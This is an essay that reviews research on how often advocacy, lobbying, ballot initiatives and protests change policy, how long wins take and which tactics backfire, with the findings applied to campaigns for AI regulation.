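Polls often find large majorities for regulating AI, and campaigners like to cite them. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared the positions of voters and interest groups on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did, according to The Journalist's Resource. A change happened within four years about 30% of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it, and about 43% of the time when 80% did.

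Overwhelming support raised a proposal's odds, but the proposal was still more likely to fail than to pass. The think tank Demos pointed out in a post on the paper that majorities who preferred the existing policy usually kept it.

Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens have "little or no independent influence" (quoted in a critique by Bashir, 2015). The political scientist Peter Enns rejects this conclusion in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman. Enns attributes Gilens's original result to Gilens's decision to look only at policies on which income groups disagreed.

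A reader of the exchange gave an example of how keeping only the policies on which rich and poor disagree can mislead. Suppose the poor support four policies at rates of 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%, and the rich support the same four at 20%, 70%, 30% and 80%. Legislators who weigh both groups equally will see average support of 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and their decisions will track what the poor want. But a researcher who keeps only the two middle policies will see poor people's support rise from 30% to 70% while legislators' support stays at 50%. The researcher will wrongly conclude that the poor have no influence, and would conclude the same about the rich.

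Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusions much. Enns found that proposals were more likely to pass when the affluent liked them better than other people did, though he doesn't think this amounts to an advantage. Neither man thinks the data can show how much influence the truly rich have, since the "affluent" in these surveys are roughly the top tenth or fifth of earners. This dispute matters little for a base rate, because it is about whose preferences influence policy and doesn't affect the 43% figure.

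Other measures also show a loose link between opinion and policy. Matsusaka (2024) cites several studies in which specific policies matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. In his own data, legislators sided with the majority in their district in 66% of 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine states.

Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014) studied a random sample of policy proposals, following Gamson, who had sampled protest groups. It found that public opinion can prevail in Congress, but chiefly on the few issues that people notice. On most proposals, organised interests hardly mattered either, because there was so little activity by anyone.

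The pattern is similar but weaker among the 98 lobbying issues. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues that drew high or very high attention from the press and government (56%), and on 21 of the other 64 (33%). The differences were not statistically significant in the original comparison, which used four levels of attention from low to very high. The press may also cover an issue because change already looks likely.

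In a later and wider review of research on advocacy, *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020), Burstein reports that researchers who test whether advocacy affects policy usually expect to find an effect, but more often than not they don't. This is less encouraging than what Amenta and colleagues concluded from studies of movements. Burstein's *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* examines 19 theories that appeared in 25 leading journals between 2000 and 2018, and finds that they generally attribute advocates' influence to politicians' concern about elections. If those theories are right, advocacy should have little effect on an issue that voters ignore.

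### Going directly to the voters

In about half of the American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to a popular vote. Voters have approved about 41% of the statewide initiatives that have reached the ballot since 1904, according to the Initiative and Referendum Institute. That rate is higher than the 28% that suffragists achieved, but it excludes petitions that fell short of the required signatures. For a campaign that hasn't yet collected them, a better estimate is 41% multiplied by its chance of qualifying.

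Initiatives seem to help most when opinion is lopsided. Matsusaka found that when at least 80% of the public is on one side of an issue, 82% of states that allow initiatives have the policy the majority wants, compared with 46% of states that don't allow them. Many of these policies didn't come from a successful initiative. The threat of one may push legislators to act, but states that allow initiatives may also differ from the others in ways that affect policy.

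Polls don't reliably predict these votes. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes research that compared the results of statewide initiatives since 1958 with poll-based estimates of public support. The polls overstated support for initiatives that went too far to the left or right. A group whose AI measure polls at 60% should therefore expect a closer vote, especially if the measure is drastic.

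### Why defenders of the status quo win

Some of the advantage comes from the rules. A bill has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers and then past the president, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Opponents only need to stop it at one of these points.

Many proposals fail without anyone opposing them. Over 40% of the sides in Baumgartner and colleagues' study reported a lack of attention, interest or support. Legislative leaders have time for very few issues, and some of those leaders wrote the policy that the challengers want to replace. On 17 of the 98 issues, nobody organised to defend the existing policy, in most cases presumably because it was in no danger.

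When a fight does begin, defenders of the status quo have the easier argument. They can warn that a proposal will cost more than its supporters think or have side effects, and people respond more strongly to threats than to opportunities. Defenders also nearly always agree that they want no change. AI safety advocates could easily split between a licensing bill and a testing bill, while companies that oppose both can work together.

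One explanation Baumgartner and colleagues offer for the weak link between money and winning is that existing policy reflects earlier fights. If wealthy groups won those fights, they now need only keep what they have, so a study of recent fights will understate their power.

A legislative stalemate over AI favours whoever benefits from current law. If companies can train stronger systems without a permit, they can keep doing so while Congress does nothing, and the technology will keep changing.

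### When advocates are the ones blocking

The status quo favors safety advocates when someone proposes to repeal a safety rule or to stop states from regulating AI, because they win if nothing changes. In the 98 issues, policy stayed the same 69% of the time over two years and 59% over four. In the team's model, a typical defending side has an 88% chance of success over two years if the administration isn't pushing for the change, but only 29% if it is. Safety advocates can therefore expect to lose more often than not when the White House wants a repeal.

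Advocates trying to block a proposal may also have to defeat it repeatedly. If it returns in every Congress and they have an 88% chance of blocking it each time, independently, their chance of blocking it through five Congresses is 53%. They have to watch budget and defence bills as well as AI bills, because provisions can be attached to other legislation.

Blocking a policy succeeds more often than passing one, but extra money may improve the chances of each by a similar amount. Baumgartner and colleagues' model compares sides at the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources relative to their opponents. The two-year chance of success is 76% at the lower level and 94% at the higher level for defenders of the status quo, and 17% and 32% for challengers. A donor choosing between them should compare the gains, 18 points and 15 points, rather than the final success rates. These are correlations,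 and over four years the gain was weaker for defenders and undetectable for challengers. The choice should depend mostly on what is at stake in each fight, since blocking can preserve a safety rule but cannot create one.

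## How long does winning take?

Policy had not changed after four years on 58 of the 98 lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. Some of the proposals on those issues would pass later and others never would, but a four-year study can't show which. The difference matters a great deal to campaigners who think they have only a few years.

*Audacious Philanthropy*, by Ditkoff and Grindle (Harvard Business Review, 2017), covers 15 large social changes, including hospice care, school lunches, same-sex marriage and the end of apartheid. Nearly 90% of the efforts, which must mean 13 of the 15, took more than 20 years, and the median was about 45 years.

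These durations depend heavily on the choice of start and end dates. The focused push for same-sex marriage that Ditkoff and Grindle describe began in the early 2000s and ended with the Supreme Court's ruling in 2015, but the wider movement for gay rights is decades older. Ditkoff and Grindle date nationwide access to 911, the American emergency number, to 1968, but that was the year of the first 911 call, and the service took decades to spread. Some of the 15 cases, such as *Sesame Street* and a chain of Indian eye hospitals, were not campaigns for a law.

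Ditkoff, Grindle and colleagues (2017) studied only successful efforts in *15 Success Stories of Audacious Philanthropy for Large-Scale Social Impact*, and they say their data set is too small to establish a causal connection. The median shows how long these 15 efforts took to succeed. It can't be used to estimate a new campaign's chance of winning within 45 years, because the data set leaves out efforts that lasted as long and failed.

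### Campaigns that are still waiting

Leaving out unfinished campaigns also makes the wait look shorter than it is. Suppose 100 campaigns start in the same year, each with a 5% chance of winning every year, and a researcher checks on them 20 years later. About 64 will have won. If the researcher averages only those, the typical wait will appear to be nine years. The true average is 20 years, because the other 36 campaigns will each take more than 20 years to win.

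Statisticians call those 36 cases censored. Event history analysis, the standard method for such data, includes each campaign for as long as the researcher observed it. Here that gives 64 wins in about 1,280 campaign-years, or the correct rate of 5% a year.

The American suffrage movement took 72 years to win nationally, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1920 (*On Their Shoulders*). *How Movements Win* (McCammon, Campbell and colleagues) covers the state campaigns from 1866 to 1919 and finds that suffragists won significant voting rights in 29 states before the Nineteenth Amendment. They had organised in every state except Wyoming (McCammon 2001), so they had won in about 60% of the states where they organised. An event history analysis also includes the states where they had not yet won.

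McCammon and colleagues concluded that changes in women's position in society, along with the movement's resources and arguments, helped bring about the wins. If so, a state's yearly chance of a win rose as society changed. *Social Movement Policy Success* (2006) applies the same method to the repeal of state sodomy laws between 1969 and 1998. The Supreme Court struck down the surviving laws in 2003, so a national decision ended the remaining state fights in this case too.

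Researchers have timed maximalist campaigns, the mass campaigns to remove a government or win independence, in more detail. *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson 2018) analysed 250 of them from 1945 to 2006, treating failed and ongoing campaigns as censored. In the paper's model, a nonviolent campaign has about a 25% chance of success in its first year and, if it is still going, about a 10% chance in its tenth. The yearly chance hardly changes for violent campaigns.

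Williamson argues that nonviolent campaigns weaken with age because participants lose heart and soldiers who have watched their comrades obey orders for a year stop expecting them to desert. In his data, 47% of nonviolent campaigns provoked defections from the security forces at some point, but of those with no defections in their first year, only 22% provoked any later.

The same decline could appear even if no campaign weakened. If half of all campaigns had a 40% chance of winning each year and the other half had a 5% chance, 22.5% would win in the first year. By the tenth year, nearly all the strong campaigns would have won and left the data, so the yearly rate among those remaining would be below 6%. Williamson controls for campaign size, repression and other differences between campaigns, but he can only control for differences recorded in the data. An organiser whose campaign has entered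 its fifth year should be less hopeful under either explanation, but if the campaign hasn't weakened, there may be no problem to fix.

Compounding yearly chances like these also overstates the share of campaigns that win, because many collapse first. If the chance fell in even steps from 25% to 10% over ten years, and every campaign kept going until it won, about 86% would win within that time. In Chenoweth's wider dataset, only about two-thirds of nonviolent campaigns achieved even limited success.

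A later study by Ilker Kalin and colleagues covers 381 maximalist campaigns from 1945 to 2013. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* reports that 30% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded within a year and 51% within three. The figures for violent campaigns were 9% and 13%.

Those waits are far shorter than 45 years, partly because they are measured from a later point. In Williamson's data, a campaign begins only when it can bring at least 1,000 people onto the streets, so the earlier years of meetings and pamphlets aren't counted. Kalin suggests that activists may do better to build broad support before they launch visible action, which would shorten the recorded campaign without necessarily shortening the whole effort.

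### From a long-run rate to a short window

A forecaster often has a figure such as "half of these campaigns win within 20 years" and needs the chance for the next three or five. The conversion uses the annual hazard, *h*, which is the probability that a campaign that has not yet succeeded does so in the coming year. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year without a win is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years without one is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The share *P* that wins within *T* years is everything else:

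P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Solving for the hazard gives:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

With *P* at 50% and *T* at 20 years, *h* is about 3.4%. The chance of a win within three years is then 1 − 0.966³, or about 10%, and within five years it is about 16%. Dividing 50% by 20 gives 2.5% a year, which is too low because campaigns that win early are no longer trying in later years.

| Long-run figure | Per year | Within three years | Within five years |
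|---|---|---|---|
| Half of campaigns win within 20 years | 3.4% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% of states grant significant voting rights within 53 years | 1.7% | 5% | 8% |
| Ditkoff and Grindle's median, if every such effort succeeded | 1.5% | 5% | 7% |
| The same median, if only half of such efforts succeeded | 0.6% | 2% | 3% |

The suffrage row is a rough estimate because several western territories became states partway through the period and had less time to act. The last two rows differ by a factor of more than two because nobody knows how many comparable efforts failed. Gamson's 49% isn't in the table because his groups lasted for very different lengths of time, so there is no single *T* to put in the formula.

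Extrapolating a short-run rate over a long period is even riskier. Policy changed on 41% of the 98 lobbying issues within four years. If the yearly chance of change on the remaining issues stayed constant, policy would change on 93% of the 98 within 20 years, which is hard to believe. That chance was already falling during the study, from about 17% a year in the first two years to about 8% in the next two. As with the maximalist campaigns, the easier cases may have finished first.

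### Quiet decades and sudden change

Assuming the same chance of winning every year also fails because wins tend to cluster. At 1.7% a year, we would expect about eight of the 41 states where women still lacked the vote after 1896 to have granted it by the end of 1909. None did, and most of the movement's state victories came in the next decade.

Frank Baumgartner, who later led the study of the 98 issues, and Bryan Jones described this pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. For long periods, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies controls an issue while outsiders ignore it. Then critics change how people see the issue, or take it to a court or committee that the circle doesn't control. As more people join in, they attract others, and policy can change more in three years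 than in the previous thirty.

A long-run average can obscure large differences between years. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of winning in a quiet year and a 20% chance in an open one, and that one year in eight is open. The average is about 3.4% a year, the same as in the worked example. But the chance of winning within the next five years is about 5% if all five are quiet and about 38% if two are open. The average implies a five-year chance of about 16%, which is a reasonable forecast only if the forecaster can't tell quiet years from open ones.

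In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tried to explain when major policy change becomes possible, based on nearly 250 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that a policy window opens when officials are worried about a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. Some windows open on predictable dates, such as the start of a new administration or the expiry of an old law. Windows close quickly, so a group that starts drafting its bill when one opens will probably be too late.

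Kingdon's theory explains past laws better than it forecasts new ones. Whenever a law passes, a historian can find the policy window that let it through, but historians rarely study the windows that closed without a law. Gamson's data allow a limited test. According to Giugni, the 53 groups did about as well in quiet times as in turbulent ones, though political crises seemed to affect their results.

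Accidents can also create opportunities to pass laws, by acting as focusing events: sudden, visible events that push an issue onto the political agenda. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months.

Thomas Birkland compared oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that a disaster's effect on policy depends partly on whether organised advocates are ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but no comparable group pressed for action on them, and Congress debated new policy less.

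An AI safety group could reasonably spend quiet years preparing for such an event, even if its yearly chance of success looks poor. But it may overestimate how much the event would help, because people remember the accidents that led to laws. A fair base rate would also count similar accidents that led to nothing.

### Brent Spar

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the North Atlantic. Greenpeace began its protest in April (Pop History Dig, *The Brent Spar Fight*), and activists occupied the platform. On 20 June Shell announced that it would dispose of the platform on land (Mösch 2005, *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On*). The campaign had lasted about two months, and the consumer boycott only about ten days.

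Times Higher Education puts the boycott's effect on sales at Shell's 1,700 German petrol stations at a loss of between 10% and 20%, while The Independent and Greenpeace's *Brent Spar the sea is not a dustbin* both put the loss at about 50%. According to The Independent, the boycott played a leading part, but pressure from the German, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments was decisive.

Giugni uses the case to warn that even when a protest's victory seems this obvious, a researcher can't rule out that a third party caused it. The governments may have been responding to the public anger that Greenpeace had stirred up. If so, the protest still mattered, but the boycott might not have worked without ministers' support.

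Several things made a quick win possible. Shell could end the dispute with one decision, without waiting for a legislature. Drivers could easily punish Shell by buying petrol elsewhere. The concession was embarrassing but didn't affect Shell's main business. A general ban on sinking oil platforms took until 1998, according to Greenpeace's *Brent-Spar-Kampagne* (2015).

Corporate campaigns aren't always this fast. Ditkoff and Grindle describe Florida tomato pickers who marched and held hunger strikes against growers for years, starting in 1996, with little effect. They then turned to the growers' customers. A boycott of Taco Bell won higher pay and monitoring in 2005, and the growers agreed to reforms in 2010. European campaigners against genetically modified crops also pressured companies that sold to the public.

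An AI company might withdraw one unpopular product as quickly as Shell changed its plan. A demand to stop training stronger systems would probably take longer to win, because it would threaten the company's main business, as a demand to stop selling oil would threaten Shell's.

### Do wins last?

A slow win is worth more if it is permanent. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He used a regression discontinuity design. A measure with 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one with 49.5%, so any large difference in what happened to them later should come from the result of the vote.

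Passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, as were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, because their supporters had got them adopted later. A donor who assumed that narrowly defeated policies never return would overestimate the long-run effect of winning by about a factor of two.

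*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found a similar pattern in local votes on land conservation. Municipalities where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums and pass about 0.28 more than they would have if the measure had passed. Advocates thus made up for roughly one narrow defeat in four by trying again.

Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to a fall in salience, which is how important the public considers an issue relative to others. After the vote, most people stop thinking about the policy, and anyone who wants to repeal it has to revive their interest.

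AI laws could be less durable than these state policies. Freitas-Groff finds that policies persist less when they are likely to attract more interest after the vote, and AI may well stay in the news. A rule written for today's systems could also remain in force long after developers have moved on to systems it doesn't cover.

A ruling can also be in force for years before it has much effect. Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) examines what followed *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools. Ten years after the ruling, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then allowed federal officials to withhold money from districts that stayed segregated, and by the 1972–73 school year the figure was about 91%.

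Rosenberg's critics reply that the ruling encouraged the civil rights movement, which helped win the 1964 act, so counting children in classrooms misses some of what the lawyers achieved. Rosenberg found little evidence of that influence. Even if the critics are right, Black families in the South waited a decade before the ruling changed most of their children's schools. Campaigners for an AI testing law should likewise allow time for a regulator to hire people who can judge the tests, and for courts to resolve the developers' lawsuits.

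## Does protest cause change, and which tactics backfire?

Large protests tend to form where opinion is already moving towards the protesters, so the places with protests might have changed their policies anyway. Suppose 100 towns are considering a new rule. In 50 of them opinion is shifting in its favour, and 30 of those will adopt it with or without a march. Only five of the other 50 will. Protesters march in 40 of the first 50 towns and in ten of the others, choosing at random within each group, and the marches have no effect. The rule will still pass in about 50% of the towns that had a march and 20% of the towns that didn't.

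Researchers can compare towns with similar opinions, but only if someone has measured those opinions well. Choosing protest locations at random would be more reliable, but nobody has managed to do that. The best evidence therefore comes from natural experiments, which replace random assignment with a chance event, usually rain in the case of protests.

### How rain can replace a lottery

The Tea Party, an American conservative movement opposed to taxes and government spending, held its first large national protest on 15 April 2009, the income tax filing deadline. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather that day to estimate the rallies' effects.

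The researchers sorted 2,758 counties into 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain and 2,170 that had less. Counties that are usually wet in April may also differ politically, so the researchers compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain. Among those counties, rain on that day was a matter of luck. They also adjusted for region, population, income, race and earlier election results.

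The researchers then checked whether rain kept people at home, and found that it cut attendance by about half. They also checked whether the counties where it rained in April 2009 had already voted differently from the others in November 2008, since the rallies couldn't have caused a difference that early. They found no significant difference.

In the November 2010 House elections, the Republican vote share was 1.55 percentage points higher in places where the weather had been dry on the day of the Tea Party rallies in April 2009. The extra Republican votes in those places equaled about 1% of the population, while Democratic votes hardly differed, which suggests the rallies mainly brought out extra Republican voters.

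Rain reduced attendance by 0.082% of the population and Republican votes by 1.04%, so each missing protester corresponded to about 12 missing votes. Treating this as the effect of one protester assumes that rain affected votes only through crowd size. But rain may also have dampened the mood of those who came, and local newspapers in rainy areas published 20–25% fewer articles about the movement that week. The 1.55-point difference is therefore more reliable than the estimate of 12 votes per protester.

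Neighbouring counties share their weather, so 2,758 counties don't amount to 2,758 independent trials. To see how often chance would produce a similar result, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on 627 placebo days, which were other April days between 1980 and 2008 with no Tea Party rallies. On 9.1% of them, rain appeared to have a larger effect on the Republican vote share, in either direction, than on the day of the rallies. The standard error in the main analysis implies only 2% or 3%, so the evidence on votes is weaker than it first looks. The result for all the study's outcomes together is stronger, since only 2.9% of placebo days had a larger combined effect.

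Those outcomes included the growth of the movement itself. Dry weather at the 2009 Tea Party rallies roughly doubled attendance at the following year's rallies. It also raised the share of people who strongly supported the movement by about six percentage points 18 months after the 2009 rallies. The researchers think the rallies worked by introducing people who then organised together. The evidence fits less well with the main alternative, that politicians treat crowd size as a sign of public opinion, because a crowd kept small by rain is a poor guide to opinion and the effect on politicians did not fade as they got better information.

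The study estimates how much a better-attended local rally added to a movement that was just becoming known across the country. It can't measure the effect of the movement as a whole, because people in rainy and dry counties saw the same national news about the Tea Party, and any effect of that news cancels out in the comparison.

### Five protests

Other researchers have applied the method, or a similar one, to four more cases. A standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be a fluke.

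| Protest | Outcome | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share, 2010 | +1.55 | 0.69 |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates, 2018 | +2.48 | 0.64 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share, 2020 | +2.7 | 1.2 |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental protection in later surveys | +0.90 | 0.53 |
| Violent protests, 1968 | Democratic vote share among white voters, 1968 | −5.56 | 2.48 |

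The studies define bad weather differently, so these effects are only roughly comparable. The quality of the studies also varies.

In their study of the Black Lives Matter protests, Klein Teeselink and Melios ran placebo tests on rain in nine other periods, and in six of them rain appeared to have a significant effect on the vote. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, had nearly as large an apparent effect as rain during them. They suggest that a wet June often follows a wet spring, so the earlier rain may be a proxy for the later rain. Another possibility is that counties with unusual weather also differed in some way that nobody measured.

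Larreboure and González found that rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March, so they used a statistical procedure to select a combination of weather variables that did. This is a reasonable substitute, but the more combinations a procedure tests, the more likely it is to find one that fits by chance.

The Earth Day study, by Hungerman and Moorthy, had the strongest placebo test results. Rain on 22 April 1970 predicted rates of birth defects a decade later, but rain on the surrounding days did not. Hungerman and Moorthy propose that the demonstrations increased support for environmental protection, which reduced pollution and made babies healthier. The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker. The effect on attitudes was statistically significant only among people who had been under 20 at the time, and of five pollutants only carbon monoxide showed a clear change.

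A 2025 meta-analysis combined results for the Tea Party, the Women's March and Earth Day, and estimated an average gain of 1.59 percentage points in vote share. Its writer had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests against AI development, and disclosed that they would prefer to find that protests work. But they left out the Black Lives Matter study because of its placebo tests, even though including it would have raised the average to 1.71.

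The 1.59 points is only a rough figure, because it averages votes for a party, votes for women and answers to a survey. Journals may also have rejected studies that found no effect. To allow for this, the meta-analysis added one imaginary study with zero effect for each real one, and the average fell to 0.80 points, barely distinguishable from chance. Adding an equal number of equally precise null results always halves an average, so this doesn't tell us how many unpublished studies found no effect, but it does show that three such studies would be enough to make the evidence weak.

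A gain of 1.59 points in a two-candidate race changes the winner only if the protesters' side would otherwise have lost by less than about 3.2 points. The protesters' supporters also need a candidate to vote for. Tea Party supporters could vote for Republicans, but AI safety advocates have no party of their own and would first have to get candidates to take clearly different positions on AI.

All five cases involved large, nationwide protests in the United States. Researchers need protests in many counties to compare rainy ones with dry ones, so they can't use this method to study a single small march. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) counted 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020. They found that scholars focus disproportionately on large, successful protests, and that the United States is among the countries most over-represented in academic studies.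 A protest by 50 people outside an AI company's office is more like most of those 1.2 million events than like the Tea Party rallies. The natural experiments can't show whether such a protest would be less effective per person, since few people would hear of it, or more effective, if it recruits the movement's first organisers.

### From protest to policy

None of the five studies measured whether a law passed. Madestam and colleagues came closest by looking at House votes. In 2010, members from districts with dry rallies cast about one more conservative vote than other members, out of the 24 votes the American Conservative Union used to rate them. Dry weather also made Democratic members about nine percentage points more likely to retire before the election. The rallies affected legislators, but many of the bills would have passed or failed anyway.

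Wouters and Walgrave tested legislators' reactions more directly by showing Belgian politicians news reports of protests. The reports moved the politicians' stated positions and their intention to act by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Politicians can state an intention in a survey without acting on it, so the effect on actual votes is probably smaller.

In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) used reports in *The New York Times* to count American protests by the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995, and compared each year's count with changes in policy the next year. He measured policy by federal and state spending on the environment for the ecology movement, by nuclear power production and permits to build plants for the antinuclear movement, and by defence spending for the peace movement.

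Giugni tested three ways protest might affect policy. It could do so directly, or indirectly, by first winning over politicians or the public. It could also work jointly, meaning it helps only when political allies or public opinion are already favourable.

He found no direct effect in the direction the protesters wanted. More peace protests were followed by higher defence spending, probably because the same military build-up caused both. He found no indirect effect either. Peace protests were followed by more pro-peace statements from politicians, but not by lower spending, and none of the three movements measurably shifted public opinion.

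The joint model did better. Environmental spending rose after years with many protests and many politicians speaking up for the environment. Nuclear production grew more slowly after years with both protest and public opposition to new plants. The peace movement had no such success. Giugni had expected this, because foreign governments limit what a state can do about defence and because defence is close to a state's core interests. Both reasons would apply to an international ban on superintelligence, but much less to a domestic disclosure rule.

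Even the joint effect is uncertain. Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations for each test, so only a correlation above about 0.4 would be distinguishable from chance, and he could easily have missed a moderate effect of protest. But he also ran 25 tests of the joint model and accepted results at the 10% level, so two or three would probably have looked significant by chance alone. Six were significant, one of them in the wrong direction for the protesters. His method also can't separate the effect of protest combined with allies from the effect of allies alone. Friendly statements by politicians were followed by higher state spending on the environment even without taking protest into account.

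Conventional methods did no better than protest in the same data. Neither the movements' spending on election campaigns nor their organisations' membership had a detectable effect on policy, although politicians made more supportive statements after membership grew. These results therefore give no reason to prefer lobbying to protest.

In a 2022 literature review, Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, expressed medium confidence that protest movements can shift votes by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%, but low confidence that they can influence policy. The group focused on unusually influential movements with at least 1,000 active participants, and said most protest movements probably achieve little. It argued that funding several movements could still be worthwhile if a few had very large effects.

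A critic of the review objected to its confidence ratings, which were based on the number of supporting studies, with seven or more earning a "strong" rating. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance, which would be enough for a "strong" rating. The review team replied that it had described its method badly. It had looked for every relevant study, whatever the result, and all five studies it found on voting showed an effect in at least some settings. The team calculated that this would almost never happen by chance, but the calculation assumes that null results get published as readily as positive ones and that each study has ruled out other causes.

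The critic also asked whether choosing "influential" movements meant choosing cases by their outcomes. The authors replied that they hadn't excluded any study for finding little effect, and that academics rarely study small protests. So the authors didn't discard unfavorable findings, but their evidence is still subject to selection because academics choose which protests to study. The critic accepted much of the reply but still thought the conclusions overconfident.

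The low rating for policy seems right. A campaigner can reasonably expect a large peaceful protest to win some votes and recruits. Whether those gains lead to a law depends on steps that researchers have hardly measured, and on whether the movement already has allies in government.

### Violent and extreme tactics

The violent protests in the table give the clearest warning about tactics. After Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, riots broke out in more than 100 American cities, with less violence where it rained. Omar Wasow used the differences in rainfall to estimate that the violence reduced the Democratic share of the white vote that November by 5.56 points, enough in his view to help Richard Nixon win the presidency. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 10.4 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

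Wasow also found that Democrats gained votes in counties near nonviolent civil rights protests. For this comparison he matched similar counties instead of using rainfall, so the result could arise because people protested more in counties that were already moving towards the Democrats.

Violence doesn't always backfire with voters. Enos, Kaufman and Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. Both Black and white voters seem to have contributed to the shift. But people near a riot may learn about the grievances behind it, while people further away may see only the damage on television. An AI safety group that needs votes in a national legislature would mostly have to persuade people who live far from any riot.

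Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on tactics short of riots, in which people read about protests by movements such as animal rights campaigners, opponents of abortion and opponents of Donald Trump. Some protesters behaved moderately, while others took more extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six, readers supported the movement less when its actions were more extreme, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause. Readers thought the extreme actions immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters who took them. This was largely true even of readers who had agreed with the movement beforehand.

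These experiments leave out publicity, the main benefit that activists expect from disruption. Every participant hears about the moderate protest because the researchers describe it to them. Outside the laboratory, newspapers might ignore a polite march and report a blocked road on the front page. An action that attracts attention and puts pressure on institutions can also reduce popular support for the movement, which Feinberg and colleagues call the activist's dilemma.

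Social Change Lab surveyed the British public before and after disruptive climate protests in 2022. Only 18% of people supported the protests, but support for climate policies did not fall. The review's critic argued that the survey could have missed a real backlash, because people may feel pressure to tell a pollster that they care about the climate, especially when it is in the news. Social Change Lab thought such pressure unlikely when most people disliked the protesters, but someone can dislike the protesters and still want to sound concerned about the climate. The survey is modest evidence against a large backlash on an issue where most people already favoured action.

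### Can extremists help moderates?

The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by the tactics of its more extreme groups. It can be positive, if the moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the extremists do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether radical groups affect support for moderate ones in two online experiments with about 2,800 participants. People read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another group that was either moderate or radical. The moderate group won more support when the other group used radical tactics, but not when it had a radical agenda without radical tactics. The description of the moderate group never changed, so the gain must have come from the contrast with the other group.

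A study of real protests also suggests this. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek and colleagues, including Social Change Lab researchers, surveyed the same people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The increase was small. The study also had no unaffected group for comparison, because the whole country heard about the protests at once.

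These results are compatible with those of Feinberg and colleagues, because a group that uses extreme tactics can lose support while a moderate group gains from the contrast. But the moderate group gains only if the public can tell the two apart. Friends of the Earth was half a century old and well known in 2022. Few people could name two AI safety organisations, so the public might well blame the whole movement if one group blocked roads or damaged a data centre.

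The experiments also measured support for moderate groups, not whether those groups achieved their goals. Chenoweth and Schock's finding on campaigns against governments is less encouraging, since a violent fringe was seldom the reason large nonviolent campaigns succeeded.

### What experts think, and why Gamson found the opposite

Academics who study movements rate disruption more highly than the experiments would suggest. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 experts in sociology, political science and related fields ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical or strategic factor in a movement's success, ahead of media coverage and ambitious goals. They considered infighting and a lack of clear political objectives the most important internal threats.

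Respondents' support for disruption depended on public opinion. 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and high support, such as climate change, but only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness and low support, such as opposition to vaccines. One respondent, Colin Davis of the University of Bristol, said that when the public already agrees with a movement, its task is to draw attention to the gap between opinion and policy. Disruption can do that even if it makes the activists unpopular.

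Agreement among the 120 experts surveyed is weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because they have read many of the same studies and people who think protest is futile are less likely to make a career of studying it. Several respondents also objected to general questions about tactics. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia rated all six intermediate goals on one list as equally important, because he thinks their value depends entirely on context.

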